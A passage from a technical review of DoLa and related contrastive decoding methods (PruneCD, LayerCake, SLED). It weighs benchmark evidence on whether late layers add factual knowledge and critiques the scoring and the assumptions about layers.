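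There is also no obvious layer where grammar has disappeared. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* found syntax at every depth of DeepSeek-V3. If other models are similar, a probe for false answers can pick up grammatical differences at any layer. The split between grammar and meaning may be only a gradual shift, in which the part of the truth signal that ignores negation becomes stronger with depth.

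The effects of wording on a model's answers are even weaker evidence of where the model holds grammar and facts. Shaib and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues looked only at outputs, so the phrasing could have changed the answer in the lower layers, where the model gathers information about the subject, or near the end, where it selects a word. Probes, at least, still need varied training statements when they are moved to a later layer. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes used activations from the last eighth of the model's layers, but they misclassified most statements once "not" was added.

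## Does contrasting early layers with late ones make answers more factual?

The best-known attempt to apply the old rule about layers is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers". Chuang and colleagues reasoned that early layers make a next word plausible and later layers add facts, so subtracting an early prediction from the final one should leave more of the facts. The method needs no retraining or outside documents, and it slowed the models in their tests by only 1–8%. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text generation methods, still introduces this family of methods with the same rule.

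### Choosing one token

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Washington State is". The capital is Olympia, but Seattle is far better known. The table gives invented probabilities for a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of four tokens.

| | Seattle | Olympia | a | banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.348 | 0.002 |
| Layer 24 | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
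| Layer 32 (final) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Final layer divided by layer 16 | 0.83 | 8.00 | 0.23 | 10.00 |
| Logarithm of that ratio | −0.18 | 2.08 | −1.47 | 2.30 |
| Probability under DoLa | 9% | 88% | 3% | 0 |

DoLa works in four steps:

1. Early exit gives a prediction *q<sub>j</sub>* at each candidate layer *j*, here layers 16 and 24, alongside the usual prediction *q<sub>N</sub>* at the final layer.
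2. DoLa measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each candidate's prediction and the final one, and selects the layer *M* where it is largest. The divergence is 0.19 bits for layer 16 and 0.03 bits for layer 24, so *M* is 16.
3. It discards every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. "Seattle" has 0.50, so the cut-off is 0.05 and "banana" drops out.
4. For the remaining tokens, it subtracts the logarithms and applies softmax:

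$$\hat{p}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log q_N(x) - \log q_M(x)\big)$$

Without the cut-off, "banana" would win, because its probability rose tenfold, from almost nothing to slightly more than that.

Ordinary decoding would output "Seattle" here, and DoLa outputs "Olympia". But DoLa does not check which city is the capital. It favors whichever plausible token gained most between the two layers. If the later layers had raised the probability of "Seattle" instead, DoLa would have made the error more likely.

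Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four ranges and used validation questions to choose one range of candidate layers per benchmark. In the 32-layer model, they chose the upper half for TruthfulQA and the lower half, which includes the embeddings as layer 0, for the other benchmarks. They also added a repetition penalty because DoLa sometimes made the models repeat earlier sentences.

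### Scores from 2023

The original tests used Meta's first LLaMA models, which are several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The table gives percentages without and with DoLa. In FACTOR, the model picks the factually correct continuation of a passage from four options. StrategyQA questions require combining several facts.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, best option ranked above the false ones (MC1) | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
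| TruthfulQA, share of probability on true options (MC2) | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA, own answers truthful | 30.4 → 42.1 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 50.2 → 54.3 |
| TruthfulQA, own answers truthful and informative | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia passages | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
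| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |

The headline gain of 12–17 points is in the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. It was largest in the 33B model, even though that model became less truthful. Without DoLa, its answer to 38% of the questions was "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but not informative. With DoLa, that fell to 8%, but the share of untruthful answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%, which is worse if the goal is to reduce hallucination.

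DoLa also failed on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, lowering its FACTOR scores from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models store too few facts for their layers to differ usefully. That could explain why DoLa didn't help, but it hardly explains why both scores fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Names, dates and hard-to-predict words

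Evidence that factual predictions form in the late layers comes from comparing predictions read from earlier layers with the final one. When LLaMA-7B wrote that Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986, its predictions for his name and the year were still changing strongly in the higher layers, while those for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers.

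Chuang and colleagues took about 3,250 examples from a news dataset with labelled names and, for each token, found the layer whose prediction differed most from the final layer's. That layer was between 20 and 30 for 59% of the tokens in names, compared with 22% of other tokens. For 76% of the other tokens it was layer 0, where the model has not yet processed any context.

The difference is clear, but late changes may mark tokens that are hard to predict rather than tokens that state facts. In the Soyinka example, "Nobel Prize" also settled early, although it is as much a name as "Wole Soyinka". The question contained "Nobel Prize" but not "Wole Soyinka". In the news sentences, the model often could not have known which name would come next, so a late change there need not involve recalling anything. Comparing names with equally unpredictable words that state no fact would help settle this.

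Changes in the late layers can also be wrong. In the failed runs that Jiang and colleagues studied in Llama 2, plain early exit showed the wrong output only in the last two layers. Contrasting the final layer with layer 24 would have favored that output.

### Subtracting almost nothing

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, examined the early-exit predictions that DoLa subtracts in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over 1,000 trivia questions, these predictions had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final prediction. They were almost completely uninformative, since equal probabilities for all of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give an entropy of ln 128,000, or 11.76. On average, fewer than one of their top 25 tokens was also in the final layer's top 25.

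Subtracting a uniform prediction has no effect. If every one of *V* tokens has the probability 1/*V* at layer *M*, then

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log q_N(x) - \log \tfrac{1}{V}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log q_N(x) + \log V\big) = q_N(x)$$

because adding the same number to every score leaves softmax unchanged. Apart from the cut-off and the repetition penalty, DoLa would return the prediction it started with.

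DoLa's choice of layer also varied less than its design suggests. In Llama 3.1, it nearly always chose the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when choosing from the upper half and layer 0 when choosing from the lower half. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports the same tendency in the original LLaMA-7B, where DoLa chose layer 16 in over 80% of cases on TruthfulQA. This is expected if predictions approach the final one gradually, since the lowest layer's prediction is then always the farthest from it.

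PruneCD replaces the early exit with a weakened copy of the model that skips a few layers but still runs through the final one. Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time and chose to skip those whose removal most reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA validation questions. In a trial that skipped eight middle layers, the weakened model's predictions had an entropy of 2.27 and shared an average of 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's, so they were informative enough to contrast with the full model's predictions.

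In the paper's illustration for Llama 3.1 8B, the skipped layers are 6, 7, 9 and 12, between 19% and 38% of the way through the model. This result is odd if facts depend mainly on the late layers. But it doesn't show every layer that affects truthfulness, because the search first excluded the half of the layers that mattered most for fluent text.

PruneCD did better than DoLa on nearly every test, but the differences were tiny on plain questions of fact. Llama 3.1 8B answered 67.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly with ordinary decoding, 67.3% with DoLa and 67.5% with PruneCD. The gain was larger on mathematical word problems, which test arithmetic more than recall. The model solved 77.2% of these with ordinary decoding, 78.2% with DoLa and 81.4% with PruneCD. On TruthfulQA's open questions, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 37% with ordinary decoding to 53% with DoLa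 and 79% with PruneCD. Some of the 79% comes from the way answers were scored. With PruneCD, the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then explained its uncertainty, which earned full marks for both truthfulness and informativeness.

### Weakened attention and small corrections

*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) weakens the model by blocking attention. It sorts the input tokens into punctuation (including the start-of-text marker), conceptual tokens such as "popular" and "Japan", and functional tokens such as "what" and "the". In Llama 2 7B, the first token of the answer attended mostly to punctuation in layers 0 to 4 and increasingly to conceptual tokens in layers 5 to 16.

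LayerCake blocks attention to punctuation in the first of these bands and to conceptual tokens in the second, whenever that attention exceeds a threshold. This gives two weakened predictions. It contrasts each with the original,

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{weakened}}$$

and averages the two results. In one example, blocking attention changed the model's answer about the most popular sport in Japan from "baseball" to "sumo". A contrast with the weakened model should therefore favour "baseball".

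The shift from punctuation to content only superficially resembles the old rule that grammar comes before meaning, because much of the early attention goes to the start marker, which contains no information about the sentence's grammar. Blocking conceptual tokens in layers 5 to 16 and contrasting the result raised MC1 on TruthfulQA to 37.7%, from 34.2% with ordinary decoding. Doing the same in layers 17 to 27 lowered it to 29.5%. The useful contrast therefore came from damaging the first half of the model, as in PruneCD's illustration, whereas DoLa leaves the early layers intact and cuts off the later ones.

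*SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the final prediction and uses the early layers to correct it. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), the method compares the final layer's raw token scores, or logits, with those of earlier layers and uses the differences to estimate what information the model holds but underexpresses. It then moves the final logits a step towards that estimate. One setting controls the size of the step and another controls how many of the top tokens it affects. Google Research's *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* presents the use of every layer as the main difference from ordinary decoding.

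Zhang and colleagues report that SLED improves on earlier decoding methods by up to 20%. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, however, SLED raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA only from 41.1% to 42.3%, while DoLa left it at 41.1% and LayerCake raised it to 51.1%. SLED also lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 67.8% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) gives an example of an error that SLED can leave uncorrected. With both SLED and ordinary decoding, a model correctly stated that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, but concluded that Josh Blue, a comedian with a disability, could not take part.

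Other successors to DoLa extrapolate from the model's existing layers. In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) object to the assumption in DoLa and similar methods that the final layer is the most reliable. They estimate what the model would predict if it had more layers. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, apply linear regression to the path of the logits across layers and report gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on mathematical word problems. As with DoLa, better arithmetic is little evidence of where a model stores its facts.

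### DoLa on newer models

Later papers have retested DoLa with mixed results.

| Tested by | Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA (MC1) | 31.6% | 35.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | FACTOR, Wikipedia | 63.9% | 67.4% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | FACTOR, Wikipedia | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | TruthfulQA (MC1) | 38.6% | 38.7% |
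| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | StrategyQA | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B v0.3, instruction-tuned | TruthfulQA (MC1) | 47.1% | 44.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | FACTOR, expert passages | 67.0% | 55.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | HellaSwag | 79.1% | 49.2% |

All of these papers propose a competing method, so their tests of DoLa may not show it at its best. The large losses that Wu and colleagues reported could come partly from a poor choice of candidate layers, and their FACTOR test has only 236 questions. But Sakai and colleagues, who also propose a competitor, found that DoLa raised MC1 in all ten models they tested. Most of those were base models, whereas the instruction-tuned models in the table gained almost nothing. Instruction tuning may therefore affect how much DoLa helps, though nobody has tested this while holding everything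 else constant.

Confident errors are a harder test for DoLa. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to which the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had given an average token probability of at least 95%. DoLa reduced these errors from 324 to 297, or by 8.3%, the best result among five methods that need no retraining. However, it also made 2.9% of the originally correct answers wrong.

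This may be a poor trade. Across the study's full question set, the related Llama 3.1 8B gave about eight confident correct answers for every confident error. At that ratio, there would be about 2,700 confident correct answers alongside the 324 errors, and DoLa would spoil nearly 80 of those correct answers to remove 27 errors. This is only an estimate, because the smaller test set may have had a different ratio.

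DoLa's cut-off limits which errors it can correct. If the top token has a probability of *p*, another token needs at least 0.1*p* to pass the cut-off, and all the other tokens together have only 1 − *p*. Once *p* exceeds 1/1.1, or about 91%, no other token can pass, whatever the early layers predicted. DoLa can therefore correct a confident error only if the model gave at least one token in it a probability below this threshold.

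Huang and colleagues also tracked the gap between the two highest logits through the layers of Mistral 7B. For both right and wrong answers, it stayed near zero until about 85% of the model's depth and then passed 4 within three layers, so late layers evidently strengthen errors too. However, the results for right and wrong answers are similar partly because the researchers had selected answers of both kinds that ended with high confidence.

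### Other ways to get a better score

A gain in accuracy supports the theory behind DoLa only if simpler causes can't produce it. One such cause is sharpening, which widens the gaps between scores without changing their order. If a true option has a log-score of −1 and two false ones have −2 and −3, the true option has 67% of the probability. Tripling all three scores raises its share to 95% but adds no knowledge to the model.

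This kind of change can raise MC2 without raising MC1. In the original tests, MC2 rose by 13–23 points in every model, but MC1 rose by more than a point only in the smallest. Chuang and colleagues also found that leaving out DoLa's last softmax step in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 52.2% to 63.8% but its MC1 by only 0.3 points. They left the step out, so half of the model's 23-point gain in MC2 came from a change in how they calculated the scores.

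Leaving out softmax could also favour longer options. If the early prediction is nearly uniform, the subtraction adds about log *V* to every token's score, which softmax would have removed. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each additional token would add about 10 points to an option's log-score. Whether this helped the true options depends on whether they were longer than the false ones.

Sharpening can't explain all of the results. It lowers MC2 for any question where the model gives a false option the highest probability. It also can't change an answer that the model writes by always taking the most likely token, because that token remains the most likely. Chuang and colleagues generated their TruthfulQA answers that way, so the changes in those answers need another explanation. Fewer refusals account for some of the changes.

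On TruthfulQA, it mattered little which layer DoLa subtracted, although the theory also predicts that the choice should matter. Subtracting the prediction made from the embeddings alone produced 88–94% of DoLa's gain in MC2, even though the embedding of the last token contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, including its grammar. Always subtracting layer 30 of 32 gave LLaMA-7B an MC2 of 68.3%, better than DoLa's 63.8%. With Mistral 7B, Sakai and colleagues got an MC1 of 35.1% using candidates from the lower half of the model and 35.0% using a related method that drew on the upper half.

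On FACTOR, the choice of early layer did matter. Choosing it at random lowered accuracy by 1.5–7.8 points in the three larger LLaMA models, though it raised accuracy slightly in the smallest. Some contrasts evidently reduce accuracy, but that doesn't show that the helpful ones work by separating grammar from facts.

If DoLa removed grammatical knowledge, its output should become less grammatical. To check this, Chuang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the output's grammar and cohesion from 1 to 10, ignoring factual accuracy. With DoLa, the ratings rose by 0.5 to 1 point in the three smaller models and stayed about the same in the largest. This is evidence against the theory, but it isn't decisive, because the cut-off keeps most ungrammatical words out anyway.

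A better test would compare DoLa with two controls that use the same cut-off and repetition penalty. One would sharpen the final prediction as much as DoLa does, and the other would subtract each word's overall frequency. Researchers would score all three on factual questions and on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If only DoLa corrected factual errors, the late layers would be adding something useful to the answers. The facts might still be stored elsewhere, because attention in the late layers can bring forward information that earlier layers have already retrieved.
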